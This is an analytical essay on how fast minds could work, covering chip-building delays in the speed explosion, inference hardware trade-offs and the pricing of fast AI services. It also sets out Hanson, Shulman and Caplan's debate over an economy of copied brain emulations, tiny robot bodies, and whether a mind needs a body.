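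One reply is that people, unlike dogs, can write down what they have worked out and continue from there next year. We know more than people did ten thousand years ago mostly because knowledge has accumulated this way, not because our brains are better. A single human mind with a thousand subjective years and well-organized notes could perhaps get a long way by doing the same. But scientists also depend on other people to notice their mistakes and to start from different ideas, so one very fast scientist working alone might spend subjective centuries on a bad theory.

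A fast mind can also search more possibilities to make up for a lack of insight, but speed is often a poor substitute. Suppose a puzzle offers ten possible moves at each step, and a mind can solve it only by trying every sequence. A mind 10,000 times faster can look only four moves further ahead in the same time, because 10,000 is 10⁴. Someone who can see which moves are promising may get further with no extra speed.

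A mind might also produce a correct answer without recognising it, as the small language model in Iyengar's data often did with competition mathematics. A sped-up dog might never produce a proof, and it would not recognise one if it did.

Vinge's objection therefore seems right about the limits of speed. A faster mind reaches sooner what it would have reached eventually. This isn't much for a dog, but it could be a great deal for a good mathematician, because no mathematician has ever had five hundred years to work on a problem. We don't know whether a human mind would stay sane and open to new ideas for that long.

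### The speed explosion and the time it takes to build chips

If fast minds could design faster computers, they could move to those computers and design the next ones sooner. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion. He traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

The argument assumes that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, measured in the designers' subjective time. When AI systems reach human level and take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

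2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

The total time stays below four years however many doublings we add, so the speed would pass any finite limit within four years. A speed factor of 10,000 needs about 14 doublings, and the first few would take nearly all of the four years.

A speed explosion is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers considers a case in which both occur and each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After 14 generations, the machines would be over 16,000 times as fast but only 3.8 times as intelligent, if we can measure intelligence on such a scale.

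Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point, but he thinks human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits. He also mentions that Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

The argument leaves out a step, because the designers can't run on a new chip until somebody has made it. Making a batch of advanced chips takes months, and building a new factory takes years, however fast the designers think. If each generation needs *h* years of building that the designers cannot shorten, the total time becomes:

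4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *nh* years

Fourteen doublings take 18 years instead of four if each generation takes a year to build, and seven and a half years if each takes three months. After the first few generations, the design work takes almost no time, so the speed doubles in the time it takes to build one generation. The growth is then exponential and no longer passes every limit within a fixed time. But if building took three months, computers would still become 16 times faster every year.

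Fast minds would probably improve the factories too, but they would have to build and test each new machine in the outside world, which would not have sped up. Software improvements avoid this delay because they can run on existing chips. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, a program that reorganises how chips run a language model. With TileRT, a model generated text for a single user about three times as fast as with the best conventional software at the same numerical precision, and without the newest chips. Fast minds might find many such improvements in an afternoon, though software can't make a chip read its memory faster than the hardware allows.

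### How quickly a fast mind could take in information

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys per second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more. The 10-bit figure counts deliberate choices and leaves out much of what the nervous system does, such as keeping the body upright, but the gap is so large that this omission hardly matters here.

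At a speed factor of 10,000, an emulation would think at 100,000 bits per second and its senses would take in 10 trillion. Streaming music uses more than 100,000 bits per second, so an ordinary internet connection could supply all the text the emulation could read. At 2.9 seconds per book, it would read a million books in about 33 days. It would experience this as more than 900 years, so it would still benefit from choosing its books carefully.

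Supplying the senses is far harder. Ten trillion bits (about 1.25 terabytes) per second is close to the rate at which a single A100 chip reads its own memory and about three times what its network connection carries. A computer could perhaps generate this stream internally, but getting it from the outside world would be difficult. An ordinary video camera takes 60 frames per second, so the emulation would see a new image only once every 167 subjective seconds.

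Which of the two figures matters depends on how much of the information somebody has already selected and summarised. A medical article contains the few facts that its writers thought important, and an emulation could read it 10,000 times faster than a doctor. An emulation watching the patient directly would have to find the relevant details itself, and the symptoms would develop no faster.

People are also slow sources of information, but a fast mind could use many of them at once. One person talking provides roughly 10 bits per second. An emulation that can handle 100,000 bits per second could in principle hold about 10,000 conversations at once, by attending to each for a small part of every second. It would have to remember what each person had said, and it might do this badly, because a human mind isn't used to following thousands of conversations. It would be easier to divide the conversations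 among separate copies.

An AI model reads much faster than it writes, because it processes a long prompt largely in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. Shan and colleagues are preparing a test that replays real coding sessions, in which the median request comes with 140,000 tokens of text. A person would need about five hours to read that much. The model doesn't have to process all of it again with each request, because it can store and reuse its work on the parts it has already read.

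### Why fast AI models need so much hardware

Today's AI models are far from running 10,000 times faster than a human. Epoch AI puts human thinking at 8 tokens per second, so a model would have to produce about 80,000 tokens per second. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.6 produced 981 tokens per second on special chips from Cerebras in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was 23 times the median speed of the companies offering the model.

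An AI model is slow partly because each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can't simply work on later tokens in advance. A chip must also move the model's weights from memory to its processors for every token. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a small 16-layer network on an A100 GPU. Reading the weights takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

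The usual solution is batching, in which the chip handles many requests together. In Steinhardt's example, a batch of 256 requests needs 256 times as much arithmetic as one request, but the chip still reads the weights only once. Each step takes about 400 microseconds instead of 330, so the chip does around 200 times as much work in the same time. Extra copies of an AI model therefore need very little extra chip time, as long as they can share a chip.

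Engineers can make one copy faster by dividing its weights among several chips, which read and multiply their own blocks at the same time. In Steinhardt's example, splitting each layer among four chips cuts the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about six. Smaller blocks and batches make each step faster still but leave the processors idle more of the time.

Steinhardt derives a rule for this trade, in which engineers exchange *k*³ copies of a model for one copy that runs *k*² times faster, reducing the total work by a factor of *k*. They do this by making the sides of each block *k* times shorter and the batch *k* times smaller. Each chip then does *k*³ times less arithmetic per step, because the arithmetic is proportional to the block's area times the batch size. But the chips work at only 1/*k* of their capacity, so each step is *k*² times faster rather than *k*³. The model now occupies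 *k*² times as many chips and serves *k* times fewer requests at once, so each copy needs *k*³ times as much hardware.

In a forecast for 2030, Steinhardt imagines a developer that can run 1.8 million copies of a model, each at 5 times human speed. The table applies his rule to this starting point.

| *k* | Copies | Speed factor of each copy | Human workers with the same total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
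| 1 | 1,800,000 | 5 | 9,000,000 |
| 2 | 225,000 | 20 | 4,500,000 |
| 5 | 14,400 | 125 | 1,800,000 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 500 | 900,000 |

For *k* = 5, Steinhardt concludes that the developer could get 360,000 years of work done in three days. This doesn't follow from his rule. In three days, a copy with a speed factor of 125 does 375 days of work, or about a year, so 14,400 copies do roughly 14,800 years of work, about a twenty-fourth of his figure. He seems to have divided the number of copies by 5, the factor by which total output falls, instead of by 125. The 14,400 copies would need about two and a half months to do 360,000 years of work.

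Even with the corrected figure, a task that requires a year of serial thinking would take only three days. If we extend the rule to a speed factor of 10,000, *k* is about 45 and the fleet shrinks to 20 copies.

### Delays between chips

The rule fails long before that point, because chips that share a model have to keep exchanging results, which takes time. Steinhardt mentioned this delay but left it out of his rule. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, the delay is an important part of why developers can't keep making models four times faster each time they double the cost per token.

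Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula that includes the delay. Let *M* be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, *L* the number of layers, *t* the time a signal takes between neighbouring chips and *N* the number of chips. The chips must combine their results four times per layer, and this takes longer when more chips take part. With batches of the most efficient size, the time per token is about:

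*M*/*N* + 8*Lt*(√*N* − 1)

The first term shrinks as engineers add chips and the second grows, so there is a number of chips beyond which the model becomes slower, whatever its owner is willing to pay. Take a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each and 80 layers, on Nvidia's H100 chips. One chip would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights, and Erdil puts the delay between neighbouring chips at about one microsecond. The formula then gives these results:

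| Chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per token, compared with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 47 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 162 | 15 |

The top speed of 235 tokens per second is about 30 times the pace of human thought. At 10,000 times human speed, the chips would have about 12 microseconds per token. This model needs 320 sequential exchanges between chips for each token, which alone would take at least 320 microseconds. Engineers could use a different network or a model with fewer layers, but these changes would have to cut that time by a factor of at least 25.

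In practice, raising speed can reduce total output much more than this formula suggests. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 to 200. By Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold increase in speed should reduce output about threefold, but here it fell thirtyfold. Shan and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of delay. Ordinary software runs a model as thousands of small programs, and starting and stopping each one takes time, which matters far more when a token takes only a few milliseconds. TileRT avoids this by combining them into one program that keeps running, but when tested it could serve only one request at a time.

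Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's weights in memory on the chip itself. Each chip can read its memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, compared with 64 for a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so a large model must be spread over several chips.

Ordinary chips can also run a large model faster if a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses together. Epoch AI reports that this can double the speed without making tokens more expensive or the answers worse. It works because the chip can check several tokens each time it reads the large model's weights.

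These limits also slow the speed explosion. Epoch AI finds that a model's top speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. Shan and colleagues report that bandwidth grows two to three times with each generation of chips, but the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. A new generation would therefore make each copy only 26 to 44% faster. At that rate, a 10,000-fold speedup would take about 25 to 40 generations instead of 14, and each generation would have to wait for a factory.

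### What customers pay for speed

Companies now sell the same AI model at several speeds. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, in November 2026:

| Service | Price per million tokens of output |
| --- | --- |
| Background work, finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background work, finished within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
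| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Ultrafast produced tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard service for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. If the new version has the same speedup, its customers will pay six times as much from March for up to eight times the speed. By Steinhardt's rule, that speed should multiply costs by only about 2.8. But prices also depend on demand, and Shan and colleagues think that fast services may have higher profit margins.

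Actual speeds can be lower than the advertised maximum. On live traffic handled by the cloud company Vercel, GPT-6 Astra runs at 47 tokens per second in the standard version (Vercel, *GPT-6 Astra*) and 84 in the fast version (Vercel, *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*). The fast version is 1.8 times as fast and costs twice as much. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed but guarantees large customers only a typical speed of more than 80 tokens per second.

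The premium Anthropic charges for speed is falling quickly. An earlier fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same speedup for the company's newest model at twice the standard price, or $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. Epoch AI equates eight hours of human thinking with 240,000 tokens, which would cost about $10 at standard speed and $19 in fast mode.

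The extra speed helps most when a person is waiting. Anthropic's programming guide *Fast mode* recommends the faster setting for live debugging and other interactive work, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does by itself. OpenAI researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company reports that a faster model lets them fit several rounds into one working day.

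A customer who only wants a job finished sooner may do better with several copies than with one faster copy. Suppose a job needs a million tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2. One copy in fast mode works up to 2.5 times as fast as at standard speed, and the output costs $80. If the job divides into three equal, independent parts, three copies at standard speed finish in a third of the time one would take, and the output costs $40. Each copy also has to read the background material, at $8 per million tokens, which reduces the saving if there is a lot of it. If every step depends on the one before, extra copies don't finish the job any sooner.

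## Emulated workers copied for a day's task

The economist Robin Hanson has described in unusual detail how an economy might use copied minds. His workers are hypothetical emulations, so he relies on economic reasoning rather than measurement. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would get none of her possessions and would have to find its own work. The lawyer might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could also borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its wages.

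An emulated contract lawyer has reason to keep agreeing to be copied as long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept. Her copies compete with one another for work, so the wage falls to about that level, and copies of her come to make up a large share of all contract lawyers. This would happen even if most emulations refused to be copied, provided a few accepted.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expands the essay into a full scenario. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy emulated brains and run them at different speeds, but understand them too poorly to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. An employer who wants a better worker must therefore find or train one and copy it. Hanson also assumes that the hardware cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. A subjective hour therefore costs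 the same at any speed in that range, whereas the cost of a unit of work from today's AI models varies with speed.

The cost of running an em cannot stay proportional to its speed when the em is very slow. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that an em at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory. Below some speed, memory is the main expense, and slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson's middle estimate for that speed was a ten-billionth of human speed.

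### A contract lawyer's day

Hanson expects most ems to be spurs, his word for copies that an employer makes for one short task and then ends or retires. A spur would last a workday at most, and many would last about a subjective hour.

Suppose a firm has 100 leases to check, each an hour's work. The firm's emulated lawyer wakes up and reads her instructions, and then the firm copies her onto 100 idle machines. Every copy remembers waking up and reading them. Each checks one lease, writes a note about it and ends. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson thinks would be typical, the whole job takes 3.6 seconds. The original lawyer may read the notes, but otherwise she spends the day as she likes. The next morning, the firm copies her again.

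According to Hanson, spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of the saving probably comes from avoiding sleep and leisure, which use as much hardware as work does. The 100 one-hour spurs need 100 subjective hours of hardware. A permanent em who works 12 hours of every 24, as Hanson expects ems might, would need 200 hours for the same leases, and one who works eight would need 300. The firm also has to run the original lawyer for a day, which brings its total to 124 hours, so the 12-hour worker needs only 1.6 times as much hardware. With 1,000 spurs, the ratio would be nearly two.

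Short tasks also limit spurs' mental fatigue. Hanson writes in his book, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and that rest restores it at 1% per minute. A permanent worker therefore needs about a tenth of the workday for breaks. A spur that works for an hour without a break finishes 6% below its best and averages 3% below.

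Retiring a spur instead of ending it would cost little if it ran slowly enough. A retired em running at a millionth of human speed costs a millionth as much as one running at human speed, but it takes 114 years to experience an hour. Hanson thinks the whole em era might last only a year or two, and in two years this em would experience about a minute.

The firm makes these savings but loses what the spurs learn. A hundred spurs have each seen a different lease, and tomorrow's copies will remember none of them. In the comments under a review on the economics site Econlib, a reader asked why anyone would keep an em running after it finished a task. Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

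If a permanent em costs two to three times as much per working hour as a fresh copy, as Hanson's figure suggests, it is worth keeping only if learning on the job makes it two to three times as productive. A worker who checks standard leases probably wouldn't improve that much, but one who has managed the same difficult client for five years might well, because a newcomer would spend most of the day finding out what had already happened.

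A firm could also end 99 of the spurs and copy the last one the next day. It would keep what that spur had learned, but would have to let it sleep first.

### One training for many workers

Copying also changes the economics of training. Suppose training an em as a contract lawyer costs $100,000, and each copy then works for a single ten-hour day.

| Copies | Training cost per copy | Training cost per hour of work |
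| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $1 |

A single lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years also has a low training cost, at $1.25 per hour of work. The 10,000 spurs hardly improve on this, because together they do only slightly more work than one lawyer does in a long career. The firm's main gain is getting that work done in a day. If each of the 10,000 copies stayed for a year, the training would cost half a cent per hour.

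In 1994, Hanson compared emulated workers to software, which also costs a lot to develop and little to copy. The seller has to charge more than the cost of one more copy to recover the development cost, and copies of the same worker might agree to limit their numbers to keep the price up.

When training costs so little per hour of work, it pays to spend much more on it. A firm could train 100 candidates for $10 million and copy only the best one, which would cost $1 per hour of work over a million day-long copies. Hanson therefore expects employers to want trainees who vary widely, since only the best one matters, and workers who vary little. A teaching method that usually fails but occasionally produces an outstanding lawyer could be an excellent choice for this firm, though it would be a bad one for a law school.

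The drawback is that every copy inherits the best trainee's misunderstandings. If she learned a rule about leases wrongly, 10,000 copies will get it wrong on the same day. These are correlated errors, which copies tend to make together because they share the same knowledge and habits. Hanson accepted in the 1994 essay that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that need creativity, because its members would think too much alike. He thought uniformity could be an advantage in contract law, where it helps build a reputation because a client satisfied with one copy knows what to expect from the next.

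### Copying a rested mind

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes copying emulated workers from their most productive states, since people's output varies widely with fatigue, distraction and boredom. An employer could save an emulated worker's state at regular intervals, test which saved state works best, and start a copy from it whenever a short task came in. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and give its hardware to another fresh copy.

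In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander gives the example of an em surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. The hospital lets the em sleep for one night and then saves it. When a copy begins to tire, it finishes its operation and a rested copy takes the next patient, so the surgeon never has to sleep again.

Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. That estimate includes the time ordinary workers spend asleep, so it overlaps with Hanson's factor of two or three, and multiplying the two would count part of the gain twice.

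For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving the em again after it has learned what the job requires. Suppose a legal case has a file that takes ten hours to read and raises 100 separate questions that each take an hour to answer. If every spur had to read the file first, the firm would need 1,100 subjective hours of hardware. If one em reads it, sleeps for eight hours and is then copied 100 times, the firm needs only 118. This works because the questions are separate. If each answer depended on the one before, an em would have to keep running to carry the results forward, or write them down well enough for a new copy to use.

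Running an em faster while it rests can also reduce the time its employer loses. Alexander mentions an em that takes a week's vacation at 1,000 times its working speed and is back at work after ten minutes. Under Hanson's assumption about costs, however, the employer still pays for a full week's worth of computing.

### Copies that act as one organism

A self-interested em might agree to this arrangement and then try to escape later the same day. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Deleting individual members would matter to the group about as much as losing a few cells matters to an animal.

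Copying workers in a rested state gives such a group a one-time gain. Shulman thinks experiments with education could be worth more, because their results accumulate. The group could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best copy as the template for the next generation. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, though most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The subjects of these experiments would have to accept being deleted when an experiment fails.

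Deleting copies often would also keep the group's values stable. Copies start with the same loyalties but may change as their experiences differ, so the group would replace each one with a new copy of the saved state before it had changed much.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that if only one central version of an em lasts and all its copies are short-lived, the group gains this stability but loses much of the innovation that comes from workers adapting to different jobs. It may not be possible to merge ten specialists into one mind with all their skills. The version that is best on average could then be much worse at each job than a copy that had stayed in that job.

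Hanson also doubts that employers would need such devotion. Before copying, an em can agree to the terms on which the copy will live, including that its life ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Contracts and property rights would then serve most of the purposes for which Shulman invokes shared values. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one line of work may be copies of the same intensely trained em and would cooperate somewhat more easily, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

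Hanson seems right about innovation, which matters most in jobs where permanent workers would be worth keeping anyway. His contracts are less convincing for spurs. The em who signs in the morning will wake up tomorrow, while the copy bears the consequences, and the contract is useful only to the extent that the employer can enforce it on a copy that has changed its mind. Selection would help, since the ems who minded least would be the ones who agreed to be copied again.

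### Caplan on fear and docility

The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib review, thinks employers would copy humble workaholics with little personal life and threaten them with pain or death if they did badly. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to motivate people only in the most routine and physical work. He argues that the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not driven by fear of torture.

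Caplan replies, also on Econlib (2016), that the research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, and they built a bomb quickly. He adds that past slave owners could not set very high quotas because they didn't know what their slaves could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have had to kill 90% of the workforce. Owners of ems would know much more. They could run a few dozen copies under extreme pressure, as Caplan suggests in another post on Econlib (2016), and hold every later copy to the best result.

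This is a good point about information, at least for repeated tasks. An owner can judge almost exactly how well a copy will check a lease from the record of another copy doing it. The owner can learn much less from that record about how a copy will do on an unsolved research problem, where a frightened worker also has a reason to hide mistakes. The Soviet case is a single example, and we can't separate the effect of fear in it from the effects of patriotism or interest in the physics. A threat of death also gives little reason to work to a spur that will end in an hour whatever it does.

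Employers might find it cheaper to make their workers happy. In another of Alexander's examples, the original em is on vacation every day, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, but the company only has to provide one vacation for a thousand workers, much as it only has to train one em before copying it.

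*Caplan Audits Age of Em* describes how Caplan checked claims from randomly chosen pages of Hanson's book. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the 19 claims that Hanson thought were fair tests, and six of those disagreements depended on his belief that ems would be like robots. Both economists expect competition to select the workers who get the most done per subjective minute, but they disagree about what those workers are like. Hanson points out that Caplan cites no research showing that docile workers are the most productive in modern jobs. The most able spurs may not be the most docile, so a brilliant lawyer who resents being copied may be worth less to the firm than a slightly less able one who doesn't mind.

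Whether ending a spur counts as death or as forgetting an afternoon depends partly on whether one asks before or after the copying. Hanson compared it in 1994 to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much, and in his 2016 book he expects ems to see it as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. This fits the lawyer before the copying, since somebody will wake up tomorrow with every memory she now has. It fits the spur less well, because the spur stops and the person who goes on never had that afternoon, whereas the person who forgets the party, or takes Parfit's sleeping pill, goes on living. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation, where a machine destroys the body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the teleported copy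 remembers everything up to the end, and, as Shulman notes, the question doesn't cover copies that separated earlier. If what matters is how much of a mind carries on elsewhere, ending a spur after an hour is close to forgetting and ending it after ten years is close to death, with no obvious point where one becomes the other.

### Fast managers and the growth of the economy

Hanson expects ems to run at several standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, with managers and programmers at the higher speeds. A faster manager can coordinate more tasks and so supervise more people. Suppose each worker needs half an hour of a manager's attention per day. A manager who runs at the workers' speed and works 12 hours can supervise at most 24 workers. One who runs eight times as fast has 96 working hours in the same day, enough for 192. To meet at the manager's speed, a worker could move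 briefly to faster hardware and return in under four minutes.

Hanson also suggests that one very fast em, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system. An em running at 1,000 times human speed could do a hundred years of programming in about five weeks, and if it wrote the whole program itself, it would not have to explain one part to someone writing another. On Hanson's assumption about costs, this needs no more computing than a hundred ems programming at human speed for a year.

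In the 1994 essay, Hanson pointed out that very high speeds might not be worth their cost to the first uploads, because they would work mostly with ordinary people and with machinery built for human speeds. They would also learn most of their jobs by watching colleagues, which they couldn't do any faster. High speeds would become worthwhile only as more of the economy adopted them.

Hanson calls it a myth that an economy of fast minds would grow faster because of their speed alone. His assumption about costs suggests why: the money that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed would also run 1,000 ems at human speed, which do the same total amount of work. The fast em just finishes a particular job sooner. Someone who thinks growth depends mainly on research, where one discovery has to wait for another, would expect speed to matter more, but Hanson expects innovation to matter less to growth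 in the em economy than it does in ours.

Hanson attributes faster growth mainly to copying. Today a country can build factories much faster than it can raise and educate workers. In an economy of emulated workers, factories make the hardware that workers run on, so labour can grow as fast as any other kind of capital. Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own. He concludes from this, and from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, that such an economy might double every few weeks.

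Caplan finds this the least believable claim in the book, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's present growth rate. Zoning rules could stop the building, natural resources could run short, and humans would have to do any essential job that ems did badly, working at their usual pace. Hanson replies that one could have raised similar objections before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. Caplan answers that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome them at an ever faster rate. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and most of Caplan's obstacles are outside the ems' minds, so copying ems or speeding them up wouldn't directly remove them. The savings from spurs don't depend on who is right, because a law firm could use them to halve its costs even if the economy kept growing at today's rate.

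## Bodies for fast minds: tiny robots, virtual bodies and simulated training

To build factories or repair their own hardware, ems would need bodies, but a human-sized body would be too slow for a fast em. Reaching for a cup takes about a second, which is nearly 17 minutes of subjective time for an em with a speed factor of 1,000. Walking across a five-metre room would take about an hour of subjective time. The em could control such a body very precisely, because it would have time to correct each movement, but it would spend most of its time waiting for the body to move.

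### How small the body would be

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the size of body that an em can control naturally to shrink in proportion to its speed, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have a body about a millimetre tall.

We can derive this from the way strength and weight change with size. Suppose engineers shrink a body to 1/*k* of its length and keep its shape and materials the same. A muscle's force depends on its cross-section, so it falls by a factor of *k*². The mass of a limb falls by *k*³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it rises by a factor of *k*, and the hand also has only 1/*k* as far to go. The time needed to cover a distance *d* from rest at an acceleration *a* is √(2*d*/*a*), so:

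new time / old time = √((1/*k*) / *k*) = 1/*k*

A limb a thousand times shorter therefore finishes the same movement in a thousandth of the time. If a person is 1.7 metres tall, the matching body for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed is 1.7 millimetres tall.

Real animals of about this size are much slower than the formula suggests. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) uses a simulated fruit fly that stands 1.1 to 1.5 millimetres high. A walking fly moves each front leg back and forth about 11 times a second, while a person does so about once a second. Even a fly's wings beat only about 200 times a second. Flies may have no reason to step faster, but muscles also take time to switch on and off, and the derivation leaves out this delay. An em's body would presumably use motors, which might come closer to the limit.

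Gravity would be a thousand times weaker for such a body, measured in body lengths and subjective seconds. A person who falls 1.7 metres hits the ground after 0.59 seconds. The tiny body falls its own height in 0.019 seconds, or 19 seconds of subjective time. If the em left the ground as fast as a person can when jumping, it would land about ten subjective minutes later, ignoring air resistance.

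In practice the air would stop it much sooner. The force of the wind depends on a body's surface area, which falls by *k*², while its weight falls by *k*³, so the wind is a thousand times stronger relative to the em's weight. The em's grip also depends on area, so it could hold on to a railing about as well as a person could, but its weight wouldn't keep it in place.

These bodies would also be weak. Each could exert about a millionth of a person's force, so it would take a million of them, weighing only 70 grams in total, to lift what one person can. A single 70-microgram body would be too small to hold a computer that could run a human mind, so the em would have to run on nearby hardware and control the body by radio.

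### How far apart fast minds can meet

A conversation or shared task feels normal if responses arrive within one's reaction time, which is about 0.1 seconds for people. For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, this is 0.1 milliseconds, in which light travels 30 kilometres. A signal has to go there and back, so two such ems can interact normally if they are at most 15 kilometres apart, which is Hanson's figure. The same limit applies to the distance between an em and a body it controls remotely.

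| Speed factor | Matching body height | Subjective time to fall that height | Greatest distance for a normal meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7 m | 0.6 seconds | 15,000 km |
| 10 | 17 cm | 1.9 seconds | 1,500 km |
| 100 | 1.7 cm | 5.9 seconds | 150 km |
| 1,000 | 1.7 mm | 19 seconds | 15 km |
| 10,000 | 0.17 mm | 59 seconds | 1.5 km |

These distances are upper limits. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which cuts 15 kilometres to 10, and every piece of network equipment adds further delay.

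Beyond this distance, ems could still exchange messages. If an em running at 1,000 times human speed sent a question to another on the opposite side of the Earth, it would wait at least 0.13 seconds for the answer, or a little over two subjective minutes. That delay is acceptable for sending a report but too long for working together. Hanson therefore expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities. At speeds up to about 1,000 times human speed, they could meet anyone in the same city in virtual reality without moving their hardware. Physical travel would be much slower. If a truck took 18 minutes to drive 15 kilometres, an em at 1,000 times human speed would wait twelve and a half subjective days.

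AI models that exchange only text can tolerate longer delays, because they need a reply once per message rather than continuously. At a speed factor of 27, the top of the range estimated earlier for OpenAI's fast service, participants in a normal meeting would have to be within about 550 kilometres of each other.

### Whether a mind needs a body

In Hanson's scenario, most ems work and spend their free time in virtual reality, where a body can be any size and move at any speed. But some philosophers doubt that a brain without a real body would have a normal mental life.

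*Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2012) starts from a familiar thought experiment in which surgeons remove your brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, and connect it to a supercomputer that stimulates its nerves exactly as your body used to. Your experience is supposed to stay the same, which suggests it depends only on the brain.

In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) point out that the vat would have to feed the brain, remove its waste and adjust its chemistry as its activity changed. When the brain sent a signal to move an arm, the computer would have to return the sensations the movement would have caused. They argue that, until someone shows otherwise, we should assume a vat able to do all this "would be no vat at all" but a substitute body. If so, the thought experiment never separates a mind from a body. They conclude that the minimal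 biological requirements for consciousness include a living body as well as the neurons in the skull.

The philosopher Andy Clark claims that people often think with their hands and with objects around them, as when they turn a puzzle piece to see whether it fits or write down the steps of a long multiplication. He believes that the machinery of consciousness is probably all in the head, but that much of our problem-solving isn't. On this view, an em with no hands and nothing to write on might be much worse at arithmetic than the person whose brain was scanned.

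Clark's point is fairly easy to meet, since a virtual room can contain virtual paper. Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is harder to answer, because a brain constantly regulates a body and responds to it, and nobody knows how a model of a human brain would behave if that exchange stopped. But if a good enough vat counts as a substitute body, as their argument suggests, a good enough simulated body might count as one too. They could answer that a simulated body isn't alive. This may matter for consciousness, but it is hard to see why it would affect whether a proof is correct, provided the brain model receives the same signals.

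Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap describes what a computer would have to simulate to give an emulated brain a virtual body and surroundings. The brain emulator sends muscle signals and receives sensory signals. A body simulator converts the muscle signals into movements, calculates what the body would feel, and tracks internal conditions that affect the brain, such as blood sugar. An environment simulator calculates how the surroundings respond and what the body would see and hear. It is also the easiest place to connect the emulation to the outside world, for example through a virtual telephone. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. An adequate body might be enough for useful work.

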